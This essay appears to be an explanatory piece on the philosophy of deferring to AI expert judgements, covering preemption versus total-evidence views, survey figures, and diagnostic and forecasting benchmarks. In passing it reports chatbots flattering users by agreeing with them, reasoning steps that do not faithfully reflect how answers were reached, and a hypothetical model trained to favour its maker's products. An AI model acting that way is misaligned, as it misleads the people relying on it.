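# How far users and regulators should defer to confident AI-generated expert judgements

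## What it means to defer to an expert or an AI

Deferring to someone means accepting a judgement because of who made it, without working the question out oneself. Patients defer to doctors, clients to lawyers, and governments to scientific advisers. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, people have also asked AI chatbots questions that call for expertise. The chatbots answer in ordinary prose and often sound certain. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about how much weight those answers deserve.

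A woman has had joint pain and a rash for two months. Her doctor examines her and attributes them to a viral infection that will clear. That evening she types her symptoms into a chatbot. The reply is that she very probably has lupus, an autoimmune disease. It includes a page of clear reasons and the name of a blood test to ask for. She cannot judge either diagnosis herself.

If she now believes she has lupus because that was the chatbot's answer, she is deferring to it. She might instead keep believing her doctor but ask for the blood test anyway, since the test is cheap and lupus is serious. She would then be relying on the chatbot, in the sense of acting on its advice, without deferring to it. Trust is harder to define. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a philosophy thesis on AI as a source of testimony, Bell (2026) notes that many philosophers see trust as a relation between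 persons that involves more than reliance. On that view, she can trust her doctor to take care over her case and feel let down if the doctor is careless, but she can only rely on the chatbot as she relies on a thermometer.

The distinction between reliance and deference matters because relying on a judgement can be sensible even when the evidence for it is quite weak. How a person should act depends on the stakes as well as on what is likely to be true, so a one-in-ten chance of lupus may justify a blood test. Deferring to a judgement means believing it, which requires better grounds.

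### How many people ask

Her situation is common. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and 5% found it unhelpful, though a patient can find an answer helpful without being able to tell whether it was right.

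Survey estimates of AI use vary a good deal with the wording of the question. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February whether they used chatbots to get "medical advice", and 20% of adults, or 42% of chatbot users, said yes. In the same survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results and 49% used chatbots, so at least one adult in ten reads AI answers without using a chatbot. By June, Pew Research Center (2026) put chatbot use at 51%, compared with 33% in August 2024 on a slightly different question. More US adults still seek health information from professionals (about eight in ten in the past year) than from AI (about three in ten), according to a late-February poll by KFF, a health policy research group, reported by PBS.

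Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, written for the polling firm Gallup, reported that 18% of the Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI tools. The poll covered 5,075 US adults aged 21 and over, according to The Commercial Record (2026). Only about three in ten adults had at least some confidence in AI's financial expertise, and 3% had a great deal. The 18% of guidance-seekers who used AI make up about 14% of all adults, so all of them could be among the three in ten with some confidence, and the gap Kemp describes between use and trust is narrower than it looks. But even if all of the 3% had used AI for financial guidance, roughly three-quarters of these users would still have lacked great confidence in it.

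JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a UK survey of 3,287 people that the law reform charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 people who had had a legal dispute in the past two years, 16.3% had asked a chatbot for help with it. Only 6% of these chatbot users used AI alone, and on average they used 3.7 sources of help, against 1.9 for everyone else. Some already had lawyers and used the chatbot to check their work. Doing so left one person unimpressed that a solicitor had verified a building's height on Google Maps.

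All these figures measure how many people consulted an AI, not how many of them then believed the answer or acted on it.

### Why nobody can avoid depending on experts

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that deferring to nobody and looking into everything for oneself, as the woman might do with lupus, makes a person's beliefs worse as a general policy. He began by listing things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his own irregular heartbeat was premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, and for some, such as relativity physics, he doubted that he had the mathematical ability to follow the evidence.

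Hardwig argues instead that person B's belief can be rational if B has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons for it, even if B could not conduct A's inquiry, assess it or understand it. Otherwise, he points out, people would become less rational as their society learned more. Experts depend on one another in the same way. His example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

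A layperson who checks up on an expert is still relying on experts, since the way to check on a cardiologist is to ask other doctors. Hardwig does allow a layperson to refuse to defer on the grounds that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. And when experts disagree and nobody can rank them, the rational layperson suspends belief or admits to choosing on some non-rational basis.

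In a footnote, Hardwig discusses a case close to the woman's, in which a patient has conflicting medical opinions. He holds that the patient should not make his own diagnosis, even after some reading. But he leaves open how to tell which expert is the real or the better one, which is what the woman needs to know. He also defines an expert as someone who has conducted sustained and systematic inquiry into a subject, and this definition is hard to apply to a chatbot. The text a model is trained on records an enormous amount of inquiry, but it is far from obvious that the model has conducted any itself.

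### Experts and authorities

"Expert" and "epistemic authority" mean different things, though people use them interchangeably. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, holds that an expert must meet an absolute standard, which is to have a substantial body of true beliefs in the field and the skill to apply it to new questions. If most people have many false beliefs about a subject and Jones has slightly fewer, Jones is still not an expert. An epistemic authority is an authority for a particular person. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a definition on which the authority is in a substantially better position than you to reach the truth in some domain, is able and prepared to help you reach it, and you correctly recognise this.

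A second-year medical student may be an authority on rashes for a neighbour without being an expert, while a leading rheumatologist is an expert but not an authority for an equally good colleague. A chatbot could likewise be an authority for a patient but not for her doctor, in which case the two should treat the same answer differently.

Lange thinks some AI systems already qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities". Other definitions rule this out by requiring an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Lange would rather drop those requirements, because it seems clear to him that AI systems already serve as epistemic authorities.

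### How a chatbot produces an answer

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a vast body of writing, then train it further to produce replies that human raters or automatic graders score highly.

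People usually have to learn a subject before they can talk smoothly about it, so their fluency is some evidence of knowledge. Fluency is much weaker evidence in a language model, which can produce a polished sentence just as easily when the content is false. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) say that humans speak with the intention to communicate, while models generate forms of language from learned patterns. Many models now write out intermediate steps before the final answer. This improves accuracy, but Lack and colleagues cite studies in which the steps did not faithfully show how the model reached its answer.

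An AI produces a phrase like "very probably lupus" by the same process as the rest of its reply. Only measurement can therefore show whether the AI is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Choosing between a doctor and a chatbot

Goldman took up a question that Hardwig had left open, which was whether a novice, while remaining a novice, can have good grounds for believing one supposed expert over another. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about human experts, but Bell argues that his questions also apply to an AI if one reasons about it as if it were a human witness, without supposing that it has intentions.

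Many of the claims in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot check whether they are true. But she can sometimes judge the experts by watching them debate. If one side answers every objection and the other answers none, that suggests, but does not prove, that the first side has more expertise. Goldman thinks quick, smooth replies are a much less reliable sign, because well-coached witnesses give them too. A chatbot can give a user more argument than any doctor has time for, including a rebuttal of what the doctor said. But the doctor is not there to answer, and the chatbot's replies are quick and smooth regardless of its expertise. If a reply links to sources, the user can check whether they support it, but Lack and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check them.

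**Agreement.** Suppose she puts the question to a second chatbot and gets lupus again. Goldman shows with a little probability theory when this should move her. Let H be the hypothesis that she has lupus, and X and Y the two sources' verdicts in favour of it. The force of the two verdicts together is the ratio

[P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H)] ÷ [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)]

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the two Y terms cancel, and the second verdict adds nothing. Suppose each source would answer "lupus" for 80% of patients like her who have the disease and 20% of those who do not. If we assume even odds at the start for simplicity, one verdict raises the probability that she has lupus to 80%. A second, fully independent verdict would raise it to about 94%, while one that only repeats the first would leave it at 80%. Developers train rival models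 on much of the same public text, so two chatbots are likely to fall somewhere between these cases, and she cannot find out where. A second doctor who examines her without having heard either diagnosis would provide better evidence.

**Credentials.** Goldman treats a degree or licence as a sign that people who knew the field agreed the holder had mastered its methods and basic facts. Her doctor has these credentials. A general-purpose chatbot has no medical licence, but she can look up its test scores and comparisons with doctors, many of them published by the company that sells the model. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies claiming that medical AI outperformed clinicians, which found that only a tiny fraction of the studies had a design capable of showing this. The review covered an earlier generation of systems, so it doesn't settle how good current models are, but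 it is a reason to check the methods behind such comparisons.

Evidence about **interests and biases** is often the easiest for a novice to get, and it can be revealing. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Lange suggests that AI may do well here because a model is under no social or economic pressure of its own. Its developer is under such pressure, however, and although the user can find out who owns the chatbot, they cannot see how training has biased a particular answer. Chatbots are known to lean towards agreeing with the user, and JUSTICE raises the concern that training them to be friendly and validating makes them more prone to error and to reinforcing false beliefs. If the woman typed that she was worried about lupus,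 the reply may partly reflect that worry. Her doctor may also be biased, for example towards the most common explanation or towards sticking with a first opinion.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. People who cannot judge an answer when it is given may be able to check it later, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time can be open to everybody at another. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will see. Similarly, a patient finds out later whether the rash cleared. Lack and colleagues observe that people learn how far to trust a washing machine's predicted finishing time by living with the machine. This works less well for chatbots, because their reliability varies from one kind of question to another and their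 developers keep replacing the underlying model. One person's few remembered successes, most of them on other subjects, are weak evidence that a chatbot is reliable about rare diseases.

Testers who know the right answers can judge an AI model much better than a patient can. They can run the model on thousands of past cases and publish its error rate, and few patients could get a comparable record for their own doctor. So AI could surpass human experts on the kind of evidence that Goldman rates highest, provided that the testers are independent and the test cases resemble the patient's own.

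### Regulators, and three positions

Regulators both receive advice and make the rules about it. A medicines agency reading an AI-produced safety analysis is in much the same position as the woman, except that other people bear the consequences of its mistakes. Regulators also decide who may offer advice, what the provider must disclose and who pays when the advice turns out wrong. A judge may do both in one case. As Goldman recounts, US federal courts from 1923 to 1993 admitted scientific testimony only if its method had gained general acceptance in its field, so judges relied on experts to decide which experts a jury could hear. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

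There are broadly three positions on how far to defer. Preemptionists hold that when an AI is reliably better than you at some kind of question, its judgement should replace your own reasons on that question. Defenders of the total evidence view, including Lange, hold that its judgement is a strong reason to weigh together with the reasons you already have. A third group would treat AI as an instrument rather than an expert, and would give its output weight only after a person accountable for it has checked it.

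## The case for deferring to AI that outperforms experts

The preemptionist idea that a more reliable source's judgement should replace your own reasons comes from political philosophy. The legal philosopher Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that a legitimate authority serves the people under it by helping them do what they already had good reason to do.

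Raz's test for authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is that A has authority over B if B would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to B by following A's directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. One of his examples is an arbitrator whose ruling two people in a dispute agree to accept. The arbitrator weighs the considerations on both sides. If the two people then weighed the ruling against those same considerations, they would count them twice, and they might as well not have gone to arbitration. So the ruling has to replace the reasons it rests on, and Raz calls a reason of this kind "preemptive".

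### From action to belief

Raz thought that expert advice works in much the same way. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) quotes a later passage in which Raz holds that people benefit from such advice only if they let it pre-empt their own assessment of the evidence. Linda Zagzebski developed this into a full theory of belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Her preemption thesis is that an authority's belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces your other reasons on the matter. In her view, you are justified in treating someone this way if, after thinking as carefully as you can, you judge that you are more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself.

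Reviewers of the book asked what happens to the reasons that the authority's judgement replaces. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) replies that they still support other beliefs outside the authority's scope. If the woman with the rash defers to a rheumatologist on whether she has lupus, what she knows about her own joints stops counting on that question, but she can still use it to decide whether to take the stairs.

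Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, finds support for preemption in how people criticise one another. If you tell a friend to take the scientists' word for something, you can't also blame the friend for failing to weigh all the evidence. A speaker who says "trust me" can't complain afterwards that the listener didn't check, though someone who only offers good evidence can. So trusting a person seems to involve more than treating their opinion as further evidence.

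Lange formulates a view he calls AI Preemptionism in order to reject it. The view applies Zagzebski's thesis to the outputs of a recognised artificial epistemic authority within its domain.

Lange argues against deferring to AI that outperforms experts, but he first presents the case for it fairly, drawing on Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). In some areas AI systems are more accurate than people. Users often cannot follow how a system reached its answer, but patients are usually in that position with their doctors too. In narrow domains, an AI also does not get tired and can improve much faster than a person can build expertise. These points matter only if the AI is accurate, so the case rests mainly on its track record.

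### The arithmetic of overriding

Raz gives the example of deciding whether to sell some shares. A financial expert has advised you, and all you know about her is that she gets such decisions right more often than you do. Raz argues that even if you give her view a lot of weight and overrule her only now and then, each time you do so you exchange her error rate for your own. Your record then ends up somewhere between the two, so you can match hers only by following her every time.

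Suppose an AI is right on 90% of some set of yes-or-no questions and you are right on 70%, and that your errors are independent of the AI's. Out of 100 questions, you can expect this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 63 | 7 |
| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

You and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 of them, or about 79%. If you always follow the AI, you get 90 right. If you overrule it on 10 of the 34, chosen only by feeling, you will be right on about two and wrong on about eight, and your score drops to 84. Overruling the AI raises your score only if you are right more than half the time when you do it. Your score could range from 63, if you overruled the AI on only the 27 questions it got right, to 97, if you overruled it on only the seven it got wrong.

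There is another way to put the condition. Let *r* be your chance of being right on a particular question, judged by the kind of question it is. Given that you and the AI disagree, you are more likely to be the one who is right only if

*r* × 0.1 > (1 − *r*) × 0.9

and that requires *r* to be above 0.9. So you need to be better than the AI on that kind of question, even though you are worse overall. Feeling surer than usual isn't enough.

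If the AI's verdict favours its answer by 9 to 1 and yours favours the opposite answer by 7 to 3, the combined odds are 27 to 7 for the AI's answer, which is again a 79% chance that it is right. On these numbers, somebody who weighs the two verdicts correctly sides with the AI every time, just as somebody who defers does. The practical argument for preemption is that people who try to weigh the verdicts tend to do it incorrectly.

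It is a strong assumption that your errors are independent of the AI's, but dropping it often strengthens the case for deferring. Suppose you tend to fail on the same questions as the AI, so that you are right on only four of the ten it gets wrong. You then disagree on 28 questions, and the AI is right on 24 of them, about 86%. Disagreement is then an even weaker reason to overrule the AI, although agreement is also less reassuring.

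Keren, who accepts preemption but not this defence of it, points out that a believer can also suspend judgement, an option the argument leaves out. In the example, believing only what you and the AI agree on would cut your false beliefs from 10 to 3, but leave you with no view on 34 questions. The argument is therefore strongest when somebody has to choose, as with the shares, and when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad.

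### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists had evidence of this kind long before chatbots. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed some twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, which combined a few recorded facts in a fixed way. They predicted, for example, whether a prisoner would break parole or a trainee would pass a course. In nearly all the studies, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians.

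*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those made by rules. Rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were clearly better in between 6% and 16%. Many of the other studies found little difference, so the pooled results show that rules rarely do worse than clinicians but don't always do better.

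Meehl knew that a rule could miss something obvious. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knew about the leg would disregard the formula. But Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many such exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. In terms of the arithmetic above, they are right less than half the time when they overrule the formula.

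These rules were simple, though, and their builders had fitted them to records of the outcome they predicted. A language model answers questions about almost anything, so someone has to establish its track record separately for each kind of question.

### MAI-DxO against physicians

Microsoft has tried to do this for diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a paper, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, on the company's MAI-DxO system (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator). An earlier version of the work, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains the test. The team, all at Microsoft, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. The AI or the physician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a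 diagnosis, which ends the case.

A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and releases a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. The team first tried answering "not available", but this revealed which lines of inquiry led nowhere. A third model, the "judge", marks the diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A score of four or more counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. Because language models could run the exam badly, physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. They also regraded 112 of the judge's marks and disagreed with five, mostly because they found the judge too strict.

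MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another picks tests that would tell them apart. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a case from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a string of tests for nerve disorders and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test, and found scurvy.

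EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the 304 complex cases. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The emergency result matters more for most patients. If the AI's and the physician's errors were independent, only the AI would be right in about 42 of every 100 emergency cases, and only the physician in about 9. A physician who could recognise those nine would add a good deal, but one who overruled the AI whenever they disagreed would lose more than four correct diagnoses for each one gained.

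The 2025 version tested 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, of whom 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 20% on the 56 newest cases, and the best scored 41%. Nori and colleagues had forbidden them to look anything up, which drew the objection that real doctors do. The 2026 figures partly answer that objection, because access to references raised the physicians' scores on the complex cases by 14 points and they still finished 47 points behind the AI.

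A bigger problem is that patients with such cases would normally see specialists, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that specialists took no part in the comparison. So the complex cases are evidence that MAI-DxO is an authority for a general practitioner working alone, but they leave open whether it would be one for a hospital team. Nori and colleagues ask which comparison is fair, and suggest that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases.

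They also concede that none of the patients in their original set was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. A system that suspected scurvy in every tired patient would do well on such a test. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but both sets use simulated patients built from records. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

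Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy seems to come from the underlying model rather than from the panel of five. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without the panel and 81.9% with it. The panel had a larger effect on cost, cutting the average testing bill from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. The 2026 study also attributes much of the improvement to stronger models, according to IT之家, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. This is encouraging for anyone who uses an ordinary chatbot built on one of those models, but accuracy shown with one model does not automatically carry over to the next.

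### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting is a cleaner test, because the storm's actual path is known within a few days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, which gives towns an extra day to decide whether to evacuate.

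*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compared the model with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The AI predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% five days ahead, and their strength about equally well.

This is a harder test than Microsoft's, because the centre's forecasters could consult DeepMind's model alongside other models and their own experience. That is roughly what defenders of the total evidence view recommend, yet the forecasters would have predicted storm paths better by copying the AI's answer. Part of one season is a small sample, and on storm strength they lost nothing by using their own judgement. Still, the result fits the pattern that Dawes, Faust and Meehl described, this time with specialists who get excellent feedback on their mistakes.

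### How far a record carries over

Few professions have a scoreboard like that. Most people deciding whether to trust an AI with a piece of work have only its results on standard tests, which can mislead. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026), a research group that studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task.

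Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Someone choosing between them based on the index would not have expected a 17-point gap. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, however, the models as a group tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the important findings.

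The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This counts against showing an AI your reasons for disagreeing and letting it decide who is right.

Epoch's percentages measure how close a piece of work came to a standard, not how often an answer was true, and the tasks come from a single employer. A model that writes a mediocre research report might still read ECGs very well. So these results aren't evidence against MAI-DxO or the hurricane model, but they are a reason not to assume that a model with high general scores will do well on a new kind of task.

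The track-record argument therefore requires a record on cases like the one at hand, because an overall average can hide poor performance on some kinds of case. Suppose the AI that is right 90% of the time scores 94% on common cases, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 54% on the rest, while you are right 70% of the time on both. Following the AI everywhere is still better than following yourself everywhere, but if you can tell that you are facing one of the uncommon cases, you should use your own judgement. Zagzebski's view allows for this because it restricts preemption to the authority's scope, but applying it requires that somebody has measured where that scope ends.

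The record also has to be good in absolute terms. Keren imagines someone who knows that he is likely to be wrong on some question and that Sue, a sophomore, is slightly less likely to be wrong but still very likely. He should not adopt Sue's belief. Similarly, an AI that solved 40% of Microsoft's complex cases would have beaten the average physician with references, but most of its diagnoses would have been wrong.

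AI hurricane track forecasting comes close to meeting both conditions, at least for storms that resemble those of recent seasons. Lange thinks few current systems would qualify, and names narrowly focused medical imaging as an area where some nearly do, provided they have had rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a way to question odd results. MAI-DxO has a strong record on simulated cases but does not yet have one with patients.

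General-purpose chatbots are much further off for most of the questions people ask them. The woman with the rash would need to know how often her chatbot is right about patients with similar symptoms when it has only what they typed. MAI-DxO could ask for examination findings and order tests, and Nori and colleagues found that models which spent more on testing tended to be more accurate. Its 80% accuracy on emergency cases is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a chatbot would be without an examination or tests.

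## The case for treating AI judgements as evidence to be weighed

Defenders of the total evidence view accept that some sources are far more reliable than the people who consult them. But they treat such a source's judgement as evidence, which strong enough opposing evidence can outweigh.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, takes the expert witness as her model. Jurors often hear an expert from each side and weigh both against the rest of the evidence. Nobody tells them that an expert's testimony settles the matter. Lackey observes that if experts had the kind of authority Zagzebski describes, jurors would have little left to do. She concludes that people should treat experts as advisers everywhere, not only in court.

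Lackey expects more from an adviser than a correct answer. In one of her examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer only because a competent colleague has just told her so. The oncologist may know that the diagnosis is true, but she couldn't answer any questions about the scans, and Lackey thinks she should not have stated it outright. A chatbot will answer as many questions as anyone asks. Lackey also suggests that people who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains and listens better. This is poor guidance for choosing between a doctor and a chatbot, because a chatbot can explain a wrong answer as clearly as a right one.

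### Authorities who are wrong or predatory

Lackey imagines that she regards her pastor as a moral authority, and that he tells her women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces her other reasons, none of her evidence about actual men and women counts, and it is rational for her to believe him.

Zagzebski anticipated cases like this. She argues that if your doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, you can stop regarding him as an authority, because you are more sure that nobody should take that many pills than that he is a good guide to your health. Lackey objects that this is just weighing, since you have compared what the doctor said with what you already knew and rejected his advice on that basis. She adds that people in closed communities often don't find their leader's claims outrageous, because the community has shaped the beliefs by which they would judge him.

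She also thinks the track-record argument proves less than it seems to. Someone who always gave the expert's word enough weight to outweigh any opposing reasons would match the expert's record without setting any reasons aside. Someone who followed the expert except when he knew the expert was wrong would do better still.

*Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* (Hexsel) recounts a more disturbing example from Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), in which an American gynaecologist used his expertise to sexually assault thousands of patients over 30 years. Such a doctor might assure a worried patient that what he is doing is standard practice. Whether it is standard is a question within gynaecology, so if his word replaces her own reasons on such questions, she has to believe him.

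No AI is known to have predatory intentions, but a company could train one to recommend its own products. Its users would then face a milder version of the same problem, because they would have reason to suspect the best-informed source on their question.

### Understanding, and reasons of one's own

Some critics are more worried about cases where the authority is right. Suppose a gardener concludes from yellow leaves and sodden soil that she is overwatering her lemon tree, and a botanist then tells her the same thing. On Zagzebski's thesis, she should now believe it only because the botanist does, so the leaves and soil no longer support her belief.

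In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger (2015) thinks such "same-belief cases" are especially awkward for preemption. He calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and proposes a "Socratic" one, in which a good authority also helps people understand the subject by showing them how their own considerations bear on the question. The botanist might explain that yellow leaves can also mean a lack of iron, and that the wet soil is the better clue.

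An AI can be too far ahead of its users to give this kind of help. Jäger (2022) notes in *Epistemic Authority*, a later survey of the debate, that the gap between an authority and a layperson can be too small or too large. A source that is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, but a layperson may be unable to follow a source that is very far ahead. A doctor who accepts an image-reading system's verdict may not know which features of the scan produced it. This is a loss for the doctor, who has to treat the next patient too, but it matters less to a patient who only wants to know whether a lump is cancer.

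Lange also considers the objection, which he credits to the philosopher Katherine Dormandy among others, that preemption makes people give up good reasons they already have. If the botanist turns out to have faked her degree, someone who believed her purely on her word has no reason left for the belief, but the gardener who kept her own reasons still has the evidence of the leaves and the soil. Preemptionists reply that the botanist had presumably already taken the leaves into account, so the gardener would be counting them twice. Dormandy answers that the leaves still separately support the gardener's belief, because they would support it even if the botanist were discredited.

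Dormandy is closer to the preemptionists when the layperson and the authority disagree. She holds that reasons *against* a genuine authority's view have no force, since the authority has almost certainly considered and rejected them. Lackey would count those reasons. So "total evidence view" covers at least two positions, and only Lackey's clearly permits a layperson to overrule an expert on the expert's own subject.

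### The preemptionists' reply

In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of preemption that meets several of these objections. They start from the idea of a defeater, which most philosophers accept. A defeater is information that cancels or weakens a reason for belief, and an "undercutting" defeater does so without being evidence for the opposite conclusion. Grundmann gives an example in *Preemptive Authority*. Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer evidence of their colour.

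Constantin and Grundmann think an expert's verdict gives a layperson reason to believe that the expert has already evaluated her evidence, and done so better than she has. If she then counts that evidence again, she will end up at least slightly more or less confident than the expert, and she has good grounds to think the expert's level of confidence is better.

This argument works only for evidence within the expert's field that the expert has considered. On Hexsel's account of the thesis, a layperson may still use evidence from outside the field and any evidence she has reason to think the expert ignored. She can therefore reject the 4,000 pills without doing any pharmacology. Grundmann points out that if doctors ever prescribed such quantities, she would probably have heard about it, so this doctor almost certainly disagrees with the rest of his profession.

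Evidence about the source also protects the gynaecologist's patient. According to Hexsel, she can reason that the doctor will tell her the procedure is standard whether or not he is assaulting her. His assurance is therefore no evidence, and everything else she has noticed counts again. She needs no gynaecology for this, only common knowledge of how predators behave. A user could reason in the same way about a drug company's chatbot that would recommend the company's drug to everyone.

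Preemptionists have to accept an unwelcome conclusion. Grundmann concedes that a layperson in a community cut off from all other moral experts should believe the pastor, and he accepts this because rational beliefs can be false. Lackey would say that the women in the congregation have excellent evidence against the pastor's claim even without hearing from another expert, and she seems right about this case.

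But Grundmann has a good argument against letting people reject whatever strikes them as obviously false. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a player picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door with no car behind it and lets the player switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three, yet in studies that Grundmann cites, 85% of people stay with their first choice. Many of them would find a mathematician's advice to switch absurd. A policy of following experts except when you are certain they are wrong would fail in such cases. Lackey's other policy, to follow them except when you *know* they are wrong, is sound but hard to apply, because an expert's disagreement is usually a reason to doubt that you know.

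In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann (2026) extends this defence to the ten most common challenges to preemption. The dispute is now much narrower than it was in 2012. Neither side expects people to believe a source they have good independent reason to distrust.

### Lange's four conditions

Lange thinks the objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. A doctor who is asked something beyond her expertise may hesitate or contradict herself, and he thinks AI systems show fewer such signs. Users who know that a system has an excellent record may also assume it has already considered whatever they know, and they cannot check this if the system returns only a verdict.

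His proposal is that people should defer by default to an AI that has earned recognition as an authority, but withhold deference, or reconsider it, if any of four conditions holds:

1. **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the AI.
2. **Unreliability.** There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
3. **Conflicting authority.** A human expert or another AI of comparable reliability disagrees.
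4. **Novel evidence.** The user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Meehl's professor with the broken leg is a case of novel evidence. Lange suggests that a user who has such evidence either give it to the AI and ask for a new assessment, or weigh it against the AI's answer themselves.

Lange presents this as a total evidence view, and under his general definition, users combine the AI's output with their own reasons. But in his procedure, a user who finds none of the four conditions defers. That is very close to what Constantin and Grundmann recommend, and their exceptions for other fields and ignored evidence closely match his first and fourth conditions. Users following Lange's procedure would nearly always do the same thing as users following limited preemption.

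### The same case in odds

In the earlier example, the AI is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If yes and no are equally likely at the start, and the AI answers yes while you judge no, the chance of yes is about 79%, as before. If you also judge yes, the odds of yes are 9 to 1 multiplied by 7 to 3, which gives 63 to 3, or a chance of about 95%.

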